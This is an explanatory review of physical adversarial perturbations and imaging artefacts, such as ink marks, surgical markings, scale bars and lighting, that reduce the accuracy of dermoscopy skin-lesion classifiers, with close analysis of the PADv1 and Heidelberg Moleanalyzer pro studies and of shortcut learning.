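# Physical adversarial attacks on dermoscopy skin-lesion classifiers: real-world perturbations and their effect on accuracy

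## What is a dermoscopy classifier, and what counts as a physical attack on it?

A dermoscopy classifier is a neural network that takes a magnified photograph of a skin lesion and returns a diagnosis, or a score for how likely the lesion is to be malignant. Dermoscopy means photographing skin through a magnifier with its own light, which suppresses surface glare and brings out the pigment and blood vessels underneath. A physical adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the skin, the light, the optics or the handling of the camera, made before the picture exists in order to change the classifier's output. Examples include ink beside a mole and a film over the lens. Similar disturbances happen by accident in clinics, and much of the evidence on how far they reduce accuracy comes from accidents and computer simulations rather than from attacks.

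The most important diagnosis is melanoma, a cancer of the pigment-producing cells called melanocytes. Surgeons can usually cure it by cutting it out early. *Skin Cancer Classification With Deep Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) puts five-year survival at 99% before the cancer spreads to other organs and 20% afterwards. Doctors and networks most often confuse melanoma with the nevus, or common mole, a benign growth of the same cells. A classifier that labels a melanoma as a nevus can delay treatment, while the opposite error can lead to a needless excision.

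### From the skin to the diagnosis

To photograph a mole with a phone clipped to a handheld dermatoscope, the operator first wipes the skin with alcohol and may apply a gel, which fills the gap between skin and glass and reduces reflection. Anything left on the skin appears in the picture. *DermArtifactDB*, a catalogue of unwanted objects in public dermoscopy images, sorts them into seven types: hair, dark corners, gel borders, gel bubbles, ruler markings, ink and adhesive patches. Pressing the instrument down hard can also squeeze blood out of the small vessels and make them fade.

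The instrument's light can be non-polarised or polarised. Non-polarised light shows structures near the surface. Polarised light passes through a filter that blocks the surface reflection, so deeper structures appear and melanin, the skin's pigment, looks sharper and darker, according to the *Review of Non-Invasive Imaging Technologies for Cutaneous Melanoma*. Some diagnostic clues, such as shiny white streaks, are visible only under cross-polarised light, according to *Optical performance of handheld dermatoscopes in visualizing polarization-dependent structures*. Switching the light mode can therefore remove a clue from the image without changing the lesion.

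When taking the image, the operator has to get the focus and angle right. *Dermoscopy practice guidelines for use in telemedicine* (Deda, Goldberg and colleagues, 2022) calls for a camera at 90 degrees to the skin with the lesion in the centre of the frame. But when the dermatologists who collected the *DERM12345* images had trouble focusing or centring a phone, they shot from other angles, and the rim of the dermatoscope often appeared as a black region at the edge. Dirt or a film on the glass also affects the image at this step. Deda and colleagues cite a finding that up to 36% of the dermoscopic images general practitioners took in everyday work were of poor quality.

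The sensor turns the light into numbers, and the phone's software then adjusts brightness and colour more than most users would expect. Dugonik, Golob and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Digital Image Quality for Improved Skin Cancer Detection*, photographed a chart of 24 standard colours with several devices and measured how far each recorded colour was from its true value, on a scale where the eye can notice a difference of about 1. Under dermatoscope lighting, the average error was 16.2 and 19.2 for two Canon cameras and 26.5 for an iPhone 13. The chart contains more saturated colours than skin does, so the errors on real lesions may be smaller.

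Part of the problem is automatic white balance, which a phone uses to estimate the colour of the light and correct for it. The dermatoscope's lamp had a colour temperature of 7,080 kelvin, but the phone's automatic white balance was set to 6,200, and one lesion came out with a green cast. Dugonik and colleagues also compared close-up photographs of another mole, which looked like a typical benign nevus when taken with a professional system but had the multicoloured look associated with melanoma when taken with the phone. They judged this by eye, without using a classifier.

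The software next compresses the photograph, crops it and shrinks it to the network's input size, often a square a few hundred pixels on each side. Shrinking discards fine detail, and a crop that cuts off the lesion's border removes information about its symmetry. The network then computes a score for each possible diagnosis. In a two-way system, the developer sets a threshold that turns the malignancy score into a recommendation. With the threshold at 0.50, a lesion that scores 0.52 changes category if its score drops by 0.03, whereas the score of a lesion at 0.95 would have to drop by about 0.45.

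*AI in Dermato-Oncology* also describes early attempts to use general-purpose vision–language models, which take both images and text as input, on dermoscopic images. Attackers can target these models through their written instructions, without changing anything in the physical scene.

### The images behind most of the tested models

Most of the classifiers in experiments on physical perturbations learned from a single public collection. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, gathered 10,015 images over 20 years from a university department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. The collection became the training set for the 2018 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), so papers refer to it both as HAM10000 and as ISIC 2018. It has seven classes:

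| Class | Images |
|---|---|
| Melanocytic nevus | 6,705 |
| Melanoma | 1,113 |
| Benign keratosis | 1,099 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 514 |
| Actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease | 327 |
| Vascular lesion | 142 |
| Dermatofibroma | 115 |

Because of this imbalance, a program that labeled every image "nevus" would be right 67% of the time but would miss every melanoma.

How the collection was cleaned matters even more for physical perturbations. The curators removed images that were out of focus or had obstructing gel bubbles, and they manually corrected the colours of underexposed, yellowish or greenish ones. They left hairs in, and the images come from several devices with both kinds of light, so the set still varies. But it contains few examples of the faults that a hurried operator or an attacker would introduce, so a network trained on it is likely to lose some accuracy on images with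 those faults.

Two other properties of the collection affect how to read any accuracy figure based on it. Pathologists confirmed the diagnosis for only 53.3% of the images, and the remaining labels rest on follow-up, expert consensus or microscopy of living skin. The collection also holds several images of some lesions, taken at different magnifications or angles. If researchers split it at random by image, pictures of the same lesion can end up in both the training and test sets, which inflates accuracy on clean images and therefore the apparent drop in accuracy on perturbed images.

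A network may also learn to treat ink as a sign of melanoma if ink appears more often around melanomas than around nevi in its training images. Researchers use the term "shortcut feature" for something outside the lesion that the model associates with a diagnosis.

### Attacks, accidents and simulations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misclassifies it, usually while a person would still classify it correctly. In a digital attack the alteration happens to the pixels after the camera has recorded them. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, give the standard definition. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a classifier $f$, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ such that

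$$\hat{x} = x + \delta, \qquad f(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad d(x, \hat{x}) \leq \epsilon,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the two images and $\epsilon$ is a limit small enough that people do not notice the difference. A physical attack works on the scene or the optics instead, before the camera has recorded anything. Either kind can be untargeted, where any wrong answer will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular one, for instance "nevus" for a melanoma.

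Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In the taxonomy of the US standards institute, NIST (2025), a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and a gray-box attacker has partial knowledge. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit images and read the results, which is roughly the position of someone using a commercial skin app. A black-box attacker can still train a surrogate model, design a perturbation that fools it, and try the same perturbation on the target. If the perturbation also fools the target, the attack is said to transfer. Transfer is never guaranteed, so success against a model that researchers trained themselves is weak evidence about a product whose internals they have not seen.

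An attack can be made without optimisation. NIST describes a study in which analysts examined 4,600 images that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had made these using simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. By the same standard, a pen mark counts as a physical attack if someone draws it to change the diagnosis.

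An attack differs from an accident in intent, which may not be visible in the image, since a surgeon's ink line and a fraudster's can produce identical pixels. Accidents vary at random, and experiments on them usually report an average, whereas an attacker can try many variants and keep the most damaging one. The average accuracy loss from accidents may therefore understate what a determined person could achieve, though it better reflects what patients ordinarily face. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* found inconsistent predictions for images captured repeatedly in the same setting, with no attacker involved.

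In a third case, simulated corruption, software blurs, dims or recolours a stored image without targeting any particular model. Simulations are easy to run and exactly repeatable, but a blur filter leaves out other changes that come with real blur, such as a shifted angle or new reflections. This difference can affect results. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* (2021) reports separate tests on artificial and natural image changes, and its remedies helped less with the natural ones. An ink line pasted into a stored image also counts as a simulation, however realistic it looks.

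### Why a physical perturbation has to be sturdier

A digital attack ends with an array of numbers, and that same array goes into the network. A physical perturbation has to get through the lens, the sensor and the phone's software first, and the result differs with every shot. Write $c_t(s, p)$ for the image that a camera makes of scene $s$ with perturbation $p$ under conditions $t$, meaning a certain angle, light and device. The digital attacker needs one wrong answer, $f(x + \delta) \neq y$, for one fixed image. The physical attacker needs

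$$f(c_t(s, p)) \neq y$$

for most of the conditions $t$ that are likely to occur. One general approach, which researchers call expectation over transformation, is to judge a candidate perturbation by its average effect across many simulated viewpoints and other imaging conditions rather than by its effect on a single picture.

Typical digital perturbations fail this test because they spread a very faint pattern over the whole image. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) notes that cameras have trouble capturing such patterns. Physical perturbations are therefore usually stronger and confined to one area, which also makes them easier for people to see. Dermoscopy probably reduces both problems for an attacker. The dermatoscope supplies its own light and, in contact use, fixes the distance to the skin, so conditions vary less than they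 do for a road sign seen from an approaching car in the rain. Ink on skin is also common in dermatology clinics, so a visible ink mark would probably not arouse suspicion.

In 2016, Alexey Kurakin and colleagues showed that adversarial images could still mislead a network after being printed and photographed. That year, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames that made face recognition systems miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues used black and white stickers to make a classifier misread road signs. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues tested adversarial examples in three clinical fields in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), and the later PADv1 experiment tested dots and lines near moles.

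### How to measure the damage

Researchers report the damage from an attack in several ways, and the same experiment can look mild or severe depending on which they choose. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 lesions right on clean images and 60 right on disturbed images of the same lesions. The net fall is 20, but this could consist of 25 lesions that went from right to wrong and 5 that went from wrong to right.

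| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point loss | 80% − 60% | 20 points |
| Relative accuracy loss | 20 ÷ 80 | 25% |
| Flip rate | (25 + 5) ÷ 100 | 30% |
| Attack success rate | 40 ÷ 100 | 40%, against 20% wrong without the attack |

The flip rate is the highest of the three measures of change because it counts every altered prediction, including accidental corrections, which offset new errors when accuracy is calculated. With more than two classes it can rise further, since a lesion may move from one wrong diagnosis to another. The attack success rate looks worst, but judging by the clean error rate, half of those 40 errors would have occurred without the attack. Some authors count only lesions that the classifier got right before the attack, which here gives 25 out of 80, or 31%.

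We can't tell from these figures who is harmed. We also need sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions that the classifier gets right, and specificity, the same share for benign lesions. Suppose 20 of the 100 lesions are malignant and both measures are 80% on clean images. The 60 lesions classified correctly on disturbed images could include 6 malignant and 54 benign lesions, which would reduce sensitivity to 30%. They could also include all 20 malignant lesions and 40 benign ones. Sensitivity would then be 100%, but half the people with harmless moles would get a false alarm.

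Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that the classifier scores a random malignant lesion higher than a random benign one. It depends only on the order of the scores. If poor light lowered every score by the same amount, AUROC would not change, but a classifier with a fixed threshold would miss more melanomas.

Comparing accuracy losses between papers is risky even when both use the same measure. Falls from 80% to 60% and from 40% to 20% are both 20 points, but the first is a relative loss of 25% and the second is 50%. The number of classes also matters. With two equally common classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% removes two thirds of the classifier's advantage over guessing. With seven equally common classes, guessing gives about 14%, and the same fall leaves most of that advantage intact. On a test set with the class mix of HAM10000, a classifier that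 went from recognising every melanoma to missing them all would lose only 11 points of overall accuracy.

The strength of the perturbation also varies, and it is hard to standardise in physical experiments. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) say in *Physical Adversarial Attack Meets Computer Vision* that researchers struggle to reproduce one another's work because printers differ and real-world conditions are hard to keep constant. A pen line on skin has no agreed unit of severity, so a larger drop in accuracy in one experiment may only reflect a thicker line.

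## How much accuracy is lost when dots and lines are drawn near a mole?

David Kügler and colleagues (2019) drew on volunteers' skin, photographed their moles through a dermatoscope and gave the pictures to 25 neural networks. In *Physical Attacks in Dermoscopy* they report that the marks reduced accuracy by 31% on average. The experiment tested only ink and paint marks, although people often quote this figure as if it covered physical perturbations in general. It did not test lighting, colour casts or blur, and Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms* that to their knowledge nobody had yet published measurements of how those three affect accuracy.

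The 31% is also a relative loss. In percentage points, the fall was about 25.

### The experiment

Kügler and colleagues' image set, PADv1, involved eight volunteers and contains 51 photographs of clean skin and 111 of marked skin. The seven types of mark, with an average of about 16 photographs each, were all plain dots or lines rather than patterns computed to fool a particular network.

The marks were real, which is the main strength of the design: the pigment was on the skin and reached the networks through the dermatoscope and the camera. The comparison also stays within the same moles, so a difference in accuracy cannot come from the marked lesions being harder to diagnose than the clean ones, provided that each mole counts equally on both sides. (It may not have, as the figures for one architecture suggest.)

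Kügler and colleagues tested five convolutional network architectures. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image to detect edges, colours and textures, then combine these into larger patterns. ResNet has connections that let information skip layers, which makes very deep networks easier to train. InceptionV3 applies filters of several sizes side by side, and InceptionResNetV2 combines both ideas. Xception and MobileNet split each filtering step into two that together need less computation, and MobileNet is small enough to run on a phone. All five date from 2015 to 2017, so the results do not cover vision transformers, a later family that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

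They trained each architecture five times and averaged the results. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the images, so two networks with the same design can end up with different weights. Averaging reduces the effect of one unusually good or bad run, but it doesn't make up for the small number of pictures. The 25 networks made 2,775 predictions on marked images, all from just 111 photographs of eight people.

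### "Susceptibility" and "robustness"

Kügler and colleagues use two measures with names of their own. The first, susceptibility, compares accuracy on marked images with accuracy on clean ones:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{marked}} - A_{\text{clean}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

Susceptibility is the relative change in accuracy, so a network that falls from 80% to 60% has a susceptibility of −0.25. A more negative value means more damage, although the name could suggest that a higher value does.

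Robustness is the share of cases in which the network gives the same answer for the marked and the clean picture of a mole:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i^{\text{marked}}) = f(x_i^{\text{clean}})\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $f(x)$ is the predicted class, and the bracket is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 if they don't. The flip rate is one minus robustness. The formula doesn't use the correct diagnosis, so a network that makes the same wrong prediction for both images in a pair counts as robust.

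A network can score well on both measures without being useful. A program that answered "nevus" to every image would have a perfect robustness of 1 and a susceptibility of 0.

### What the marks did

Drawing dots and lines near a mole caused a mean relative loss in accuracy of 30.8%, and the loss reached 60% for some marks. Decisions stayed the same in 50% of cases overall, but in only about 30% of cases with two types of red dot.

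Mean accuracy on the clean photographs was about 82%. A relative loss of 30.8% is therefore $0.308 \times 82 \approx 25$ percentage points, which leaves accuracy on marked images at about 57%. This estimate is not quite exact because it multiplies two averages, and networks with higher clean accuracy might also have larger or smaller relative losses. The error is probably small. If the standard deviation across networks were 5 percentage points for clean accuracy and 10 for relative loss, the error could not exceed half a percentage point.

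| Measure | Average in PADv1 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | about 82% |
| Accuracy on marked images | about 57% |
| Relative accuracy loss | 30.8% |
| Percentage-point loss | about 25 points |
| Flip rate | 50% |
| Attack success rate | about 43%, against 18% wrong without marks |

If a classifier starts at about 82% accuracy, a mark that causes a 60% relative loss would lower its accuracy by 49 points, to about 33%.

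The averages also put limits on what happened to individual predictions. Take 100 marked pictures and assume that the networks got 82 of the matching clean ones right. Let $a$ be the number of predictions that went from right to wrong, $b$ the number that went from wrong to right, and $c$ the number that moved from one wrong diagnosis to another. Then

$$a - b \approx 25.3, \qquad a + b + c = 50, \qquad b + c \leq 18.$$

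The first equation gives the net fall in accuracy, the second the flip rate, and the third holds because only 18 predictions were initially wrong. Solving these puts $a$ between 32 and 38 and $b$ between about 7 and 12. The marks therefore turned between 39% and 46% of the correct diagnoses into wrong ones, well above the 31%.

The dots and lines also corrected between 37% and 69% of the wrong predictions. It is more likely that many of these predictions were close calls, which almost any change to the picture could have flipped, than that the ink helped the network recognise a mole.

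### The MobileNet figures

The results for MobileNet do not fit together well. Its accuracy on clean images was 90.6%, and its decision stayed the same in 48% of cases. A prediction on a marked image can be right in only two ways. Either it was right before and did not change, which can apply to at most 48% of cases, or it was wrong before and changed to the right answer, which can apply to at most the 9.4% that were wrong. Therefore

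$$A_{\text{marked}} \leq 0.48 + 0.094 = 0.574.$$

MobileNet must have lost at least 33 percentage points, or 37% of its clean accuracy. That is more than the average loss for all five architectures, yet Kügler and colleagues say in the text that MobileNet was little affected.

Uneven weighting could account for some of the gap. The clean accuracy of 90.6% counts each of the 51 clean photographs once, while the 48% figure counts marked photographs, and some moles have more of those than others. If MobileNet misclassified the clean photographs of the moles with the most marked ones, its clean accuracy would be lower than 90.6% when weighted the same way.

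For the marks not to have lowered MobileNet's accuracy, the reweighted clean accuracy $A$ would have to satisfy $A \leq 0.48 + (1 - A)$, which means 74% or less. MobileNet got about 5 of the 51 clean pictures wrong, so those 5 would need to account for about 29 of the 111 marked pictures, or about six each, while the other moles averaged fewer than two. This is possible with seven types of mark, but the set would be very lopsided. A mistake in the reported numbers or in the remark seems at least as likely. Until someone recalculates the figures from the images, MobileNet's result is poor evidence that small networks resist ink.

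### How precise are the numbers?

The 111 marked photographs are not independent, because they come from eight people, and moles on one person tend to look alike and lie on skin of the same colour. Treating the photographs as independent gives the 57% accuracy a 95% margin of error of roughly 9 points either way. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 between pictures of the same person would widen that margin to about 14 points. Accuracy on the 51 clean photographs has a margin of about 11 points before any such correction. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the 25-point fall, but these margins are too wide for the decimal in "30.8%" to be meaningful.

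The figures for single marks are much less reliable. With about 16 pictures per type, the measured accuracy for one type could easily be off by 12 points if the networks tended to fail on the same pictures. Picking the worst of seven such figures exaggerates the damage. If all seven types were equally harmful, each with a true accuracy of 57%, the lowest measured accuracy would still average about 40%, a relative loss of 51%. Much of the gap between the average loss of 31% and the maximum of 60% could therefore be noise.

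The result for red dots is somewhat harder to dismiss, because accuracy was low for two types of red dot. *DermArtifactDB* describes the ink in public dermoscopy collections as typically blue or black, so a network trained on such images may have had little chance to learn to ignore red. Red dots might also resemble blood vessels or small bleeds, which are diagnostic clues. Both explanations are guesses, and testing them would require marks that differ in colour but match in size, shape and position.

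### The missing second photograph

The operator has to lift the dermatoscope to draw on a mole, then put it back to take another photograph. This slightly changes the angle, pressure and focus, which may change the prediction. Kügler and colleagues apparently did not take a second photograph of each mole before marking it, so their flip rate combines the effect of the ink with the effect of taking another picture.

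Retaking the photograph can itself change many predictions. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, 24 of 79 lesions (30%) in one test set got inconsistent predictions across repeated photographs with nothing drawn on the skin. It would therefore be wrong to attribute all of the 50% in PADv1 to the ink. Subtracting the 30% would not give the ink's true effect either, because the two experiments used different models and different patients.

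This objection is weaker against the accuracy loss. If someone took two clean photographs of every mole with equal care, some predictions would change from right to wrong between them and others from wrong to right, so accuracy should be about the same for both sets. Ordinary variation between shots can therefore produce a high flip rate without lowering accuracy, and does not by itself explain a fall from 82% to 57%.

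A systematic difference between the clean and marked rounds of photographs could widen the gap in accuracy between them. Wiping and drawing may redden the skin, and an operator who has to fit both mole and mark into the frame may centre the photograph differently. Discarding poor clean photographs but keeping poor marked ones would also widen the gap. A good control would repeat the same handling without leaving any pigment, then photograph the mole again. Any extra loss of accuracy on the marked photographs, compared with this control, would then be the effect of the mark itself.

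Researchers could estimate how often the PADv1 networks change their answer between photos of the same unmarked mole by running them on existing images. The ISIC Archive's *Repeated Dermoscopic Images of Melanocytic Lesions* contains 585 pictures of 116 lesions, taken in series of five, though these are not the same moles as in the drawing tests.

### No melanomas

PADv1 contains no melanomas, so none of the errors in the experiment could be a missed melanoma, the error that matters most to a patient. In each error, a network gave a harmless mole some other diagnosis, which may have been a false alarm or a confusion with another benign lesion.

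The loss on melanomas could be larger or smaller than 31%, and accuracy could even rise. A network that had learned to treat ink as a sign of melanoma, as can happen with surgical markings, would misdiagnose every marked mole in PADv1, because all of them are benign. That would be a relative loss of 100%, yet the same network would classify every marked melanoma correctly. A network that treated ink as a sign of a harmless lesion would do well on PADv1 but miss cancers. Testing on benign moles alone therefore cannot show whether drawing on the skin makes a network miss cancers or only makes it overcautious.

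This also limits the conclusions that the results support about attackers. Someone who wants insurance to pay for an unnecessary excision needs a harmless mole to look malignant. PADv1 has the right kind of lesion for studying that, if the researchers count how many errors were false alarms for melanoma. It has no data on the opposite error, which an attacker would need to hide a melanoma.

Also, no pathologist examined tissue from the moles under a microscope (histology). Cutting out healthy volunteers' moles for an experiment would have been hard to justify, and an undetected melanoma is unlikely because the volunteers were young. A few wrong labels would shift the accuracy figures slightly but would not affect the flip rate, which does not use the labels.

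The volunteers' age matters mainly because melanoma becomes more common with age, and older skin often has sun damage and benign keratoses, warty growths that doctors and networks can mistake for melanoma. PADv1 doesn't show whether ink reduces accuracy more or less when the lesion and surrounding skin are already hard to interpret.

### Publication, data and replication

The manuscript is marked as under review for the 2019 conference on Medical Imaging with Deep Learning (MIDL), but the conference does not seem to have accepted it. According to MIDL's *Author instructions*, all accepted full papers would appear in the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), and the manuscript is not in the table of contents of the relevant volume, *International Conference on Medical Imaging with Deep Learning* (2019). MIDL also accepted extended abstracts of up to three pages, but the manuscript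 does not appear to be among those listed in the compendium *Medical Imaging with Deep Learning* (2019).

Readers could easily mistake the manuscript for a conference paper, because MIDL publicly displayed every submission as soon as it arrived. Its presence on the conference's review site therefore does not mean it was accepted. MIDL's *Conference Book* reports that 47 of the 117 full papers submitted were accepted, or 40%. With an acceptance rate that low, a rejection would not show that the experiment was unsound, and the authors may have withdrawn the manuscript or published a version elsewhere. But the 31% should not be cited as a result from the MIDL 2019 proceedings.

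It is unclear whether PADv1 is still available. Anyone with its 162 photographs could settle several of the open points without recruiting new volunteers, by reweighting the MobileNet figures, counting the false alarms for melanoma and testing newer architectures on the same marks.

No one appears to have replicated the experiment with new volunteers, and later work on skin classifiers has mostly addressed other questions. *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging* (Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2025) tested three black-box attacks and found that they reliably made skin classifiers perform worse. The attacks altered the images given to the networks rather than the skin, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts what Kügler and colleagues measured with ink.

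## How do surgical ink and scale bars mislead an approved product?

Surgical ink beside moles more than tripled the false alarms from Moleanalyzer pro, a classifier that the German company FotoFinder sells in Europe, and one scale bar made it flag every benign mole in the test. Both results come from Heidelberg University's dermatology department. Unlike PADv1, the experiment with dots and lines, the Heidelberg tests included melanomas, so they show whether the errors are false alarms or missed melanomas.

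Moleanalyzer pro gives each lesion a score from 0 to 1 and treats anything above 0.5 as malignant. According to *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, it uses Google's Inception-v4 architecture, shrinks every image to 299 by 299 pixels, and was trained on 100,021 images of benign lesions and 29,466 of malignant ones. FotoFinder has not released the training images, so outsiders cannot count how many contain ink.

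### Ink beside the mole

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested the classifier on 107 nevi and 23 melanomas. They used three pictures of each lesion: one unmarked, one marked with gentian violet (a dye surgeons use to draw on skin), and one cropped by hand to leave the ink out.

| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 nevi | AUROC |
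|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

The drop in specificity is much too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for specificity is 76.0% to 89.8% without ink and 36.7% to 55.2% with it. The rise in sensitivity means little because it comes from one additional flagged melanoma, 23 instead of 22.

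Overall accuracy fell from 86% to 55%, a drop of 31 percentage points, or 36% in relative terms. The corresponding drops in PADv1 were about 25 points and 31%. This similarity isn't very meaningful, because overall accuracy depends on the mix of lesions. In a clinic where nearly all the lesions were nevi, the drop from the same ink would be closer to 38 points.

AUROC fell much less than specificity. The ink raised the scores of nevi and melanomas alike, so most melanomas still scored higher than most nevi, but many nevi now scored above the 0.5 threshold. The small fall in AUROC probably understates how much ink can disrupt ranking in practice. Every lesion in the marked set had ink beside it, whereas a doctor may photograph a marked nevus and an unmarked melanoma, in which case the ink would raise only the nevus's score.

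Ordinary variation between photographs is unlikely to explain 41 extra false alarms. *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, by Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues, examined such variation for the same product.

### Real ink and digital ink

The researchers drew on the skin around the nevi but added the marks around the melanomas digitally. To justify this, they compared the scores for real and digital ink on the same 20 nevi and found no significant difference.

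With only twenty pairs, a standard paired test would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation more than 40% of the time. The check also used only nevi, and digital ink might behave differently next to a melanoma.

Neither weakness affects the main result, the fall in specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%. Specificity depends only on the nevi, which all had real ink, so the fall is a measured physical effect. The sensitivity of 100% comes from a simulation, and the AUROC of 0.922 combines real and simulated ink data.

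### Why cropping did better than no ink at all

Cropping the pictures reduced the classifier's false alarms to 3, fewer than the 17 it raised on pictures that had never contained ink.

One possible reason is that other things around the lesion, such as hair or dark corners, had also been raising scores. Another is that a cropped lesion fills more of the 299-by-299 input, so the network receives more of its detail. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing the ink rather than from reframing, because the experiment had no cropped versions of the unmarked pictures to help separate the two effects.

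Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) note in *Skin Deep Unlearning* that cropping is also slow and expensive, because an experienced dermatologist has to do it to avoid cutting away important information.

### Scale bars

Many dermoscopic images contain a scale bar, a row of ticks that doctors use to measure the lesion. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally superimposed six scale bars from different manufacturers on images of 130 lesions. With the originals as a control, this gave seven sets of 130 images, 910 in total.

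Without a scale bar, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87.0% (20 of 23 melanomas), a specificity of 87.9% (94 of 107 nevi) and an AUROC of 0.953. The lesions are probably the same as in the ink study, since the numbers of nevi and melanomas match and both studies have the same trial registration. The classifier seems to have changed between the studies, because its training set had grown from more than 120,000 images to more than 150,000, which could explain why the two baselines differ.

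Four of the six scale bars reduced specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, raising false alarms among the 107 nevi from 13 to at least 60. Sensitivity did not change significantly with any bar and stayed between 87.0% and 95.7%. With the worst bar, the classifier flagged all 107 nevi and still missed at least one melanoma, so the only lesions it cleared were melanomas.

AUROC fell significantly for two scale bars, to 0.520 and 0.848. At least two of the four bars that reduced specificity must therefore have left the ranking mostly intact and mainly pushed scores over the threshold. At an AUROC of 0.520, however, the ranking is hardly better than chance, and changing the threshold would not help.

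The other two bars had no significant effect on specificity, so the effect depends on the bar's appearance, not just its presence. These results all come from simulation, although Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei report that the Heidelberg team also compared superimposed bars with real rulers on skin and found no significant difference.

### How a network learns the wrong lesson

The most likely explanation for both results is shortcut learning, with ink and scale bars as the shortcut features. Doctors tend to draw on lesions they intend to cut out, and Attia and Mukherjee (2026) point out in *CAMEO* that doctors also measure the lesions that worry them. As a result, ink and rulers appear more often beside melanomas than beside nevi.

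Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors on these images, and nothing in the procedure separates a medical clue from a clerical one. If ink helps to predict the label, the network will tend to use it. Suppose that ink is independent of how the lesion looks once the diagnosis is known. A network that fitted its training data perfectly would then multiply the odds of melanoma as follows:

$$\text{odds with ink} = \text{odds from the lesion} \times \frac{P(\text{ink} \mid \text{melanoma})}{P(\text{ink} \mid \text{nevus})}$$

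Suppose 20% of the melanoma pictures and 5% of the nevus pictures contain ink, so ink is four times as common in the melanoma pictures. A nevus that would score 0.25 without ink has melanoma odds of 1 to 3. Ink multiplies those odds by 4, to 4 to 3, which raises the score to 0.57 and makes the nevus a false alarm. Ink also raises a melanoma's score from 0.90 to 0.97, but the melanoma was already above the threshold, so its classification doesn't change. The Heidelberg results show the same pattern.

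The shortcut also affects unmarked lesions. In the same example, a lack of ink multiplies the odds of melanoma by 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84, so the score of a melanoma that would have been 0.52 drops to 0.48. The effect is small because most lesions of both kinds have no ink, but the resulting error is a missed melanoma, and nothing in the picture would alert the doctor.

Winkler and colleagues only suggest that the false alarms may have occurred because ink was more common in the training images of melanoma. Alternatively, the network might confuse violet ink with blue-grey areas inside a lesion, which can be a sign of melanoma. That would not explain the effect of scale bars, so a learned association with melanoma is more plausible as a common cause.

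Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tested whether skewed training data can produce such an effect. They took public images, removed the benign lesions that had ink, and duplicated the melanomas that had it. They trained an EfficientNet-B3 network on the result and tested it on the Heidelberg images. Its AUROC was 0.990 without ink and 0.902 with it. In a similar experiment with rulers, the AUROC was 0.999 without them and 0.831 with them. These experiments show that a skewed training set can be enough to cause the problem, but the researchers chose the amount of skew to match the Heidelberg results. The experiments don't establish that FotoFinder's images have the same skew.

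In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) labelled seven kinds of artefact by hand in public images, 2,594 from ISIC and 872 from a teaching atlas, and found only modest correlations between any of them and malignancy. But networks trained to detect the artefacts reached an AUROC of 0.978 for ink and 0.982 for rulers on the ISIC images. The researchers suggest that a classifier may combine several weak cues or, more probably, use differences in equipment that people cannot see.

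### Classifying a lesion that is not there

A more drastic way to look for shortcuts is to remove the lesion. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, did this in stages. They blacked out the lesion but left its outline, then covered the outline with a black rectangle, and finally enlarged the rectangle to hide the lesion's size as well. The enlarged rectangle usually covered about 70% of the image. At each stage they trained and tested a new Inception-v4 network.

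In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues repeated the tests after replacing the area around the lesion with the average of the training images. The table gives the AUROC for the ISIC images.

| What remains of the lesion | Original surroundings | Averaged surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Outline only | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Approximate size only | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Nothing, with at least the standard large box | 0.711 | 0.598 |

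With the lesion completely hidden, the network still scored 0.711. Entirely blank images gave the expected 0.50, so the result does not come from a fault in the test. Networks trained on ISIC images and tested on a different collection, the teaching atlas, scored a similar 0.715 with the largest box. Averaging out the surroundings reduced the score from 0.711 to 0.598, so most of the signal came from them. The rest may come from the position of the box, and from its size where a lesion was too big for the standard one.

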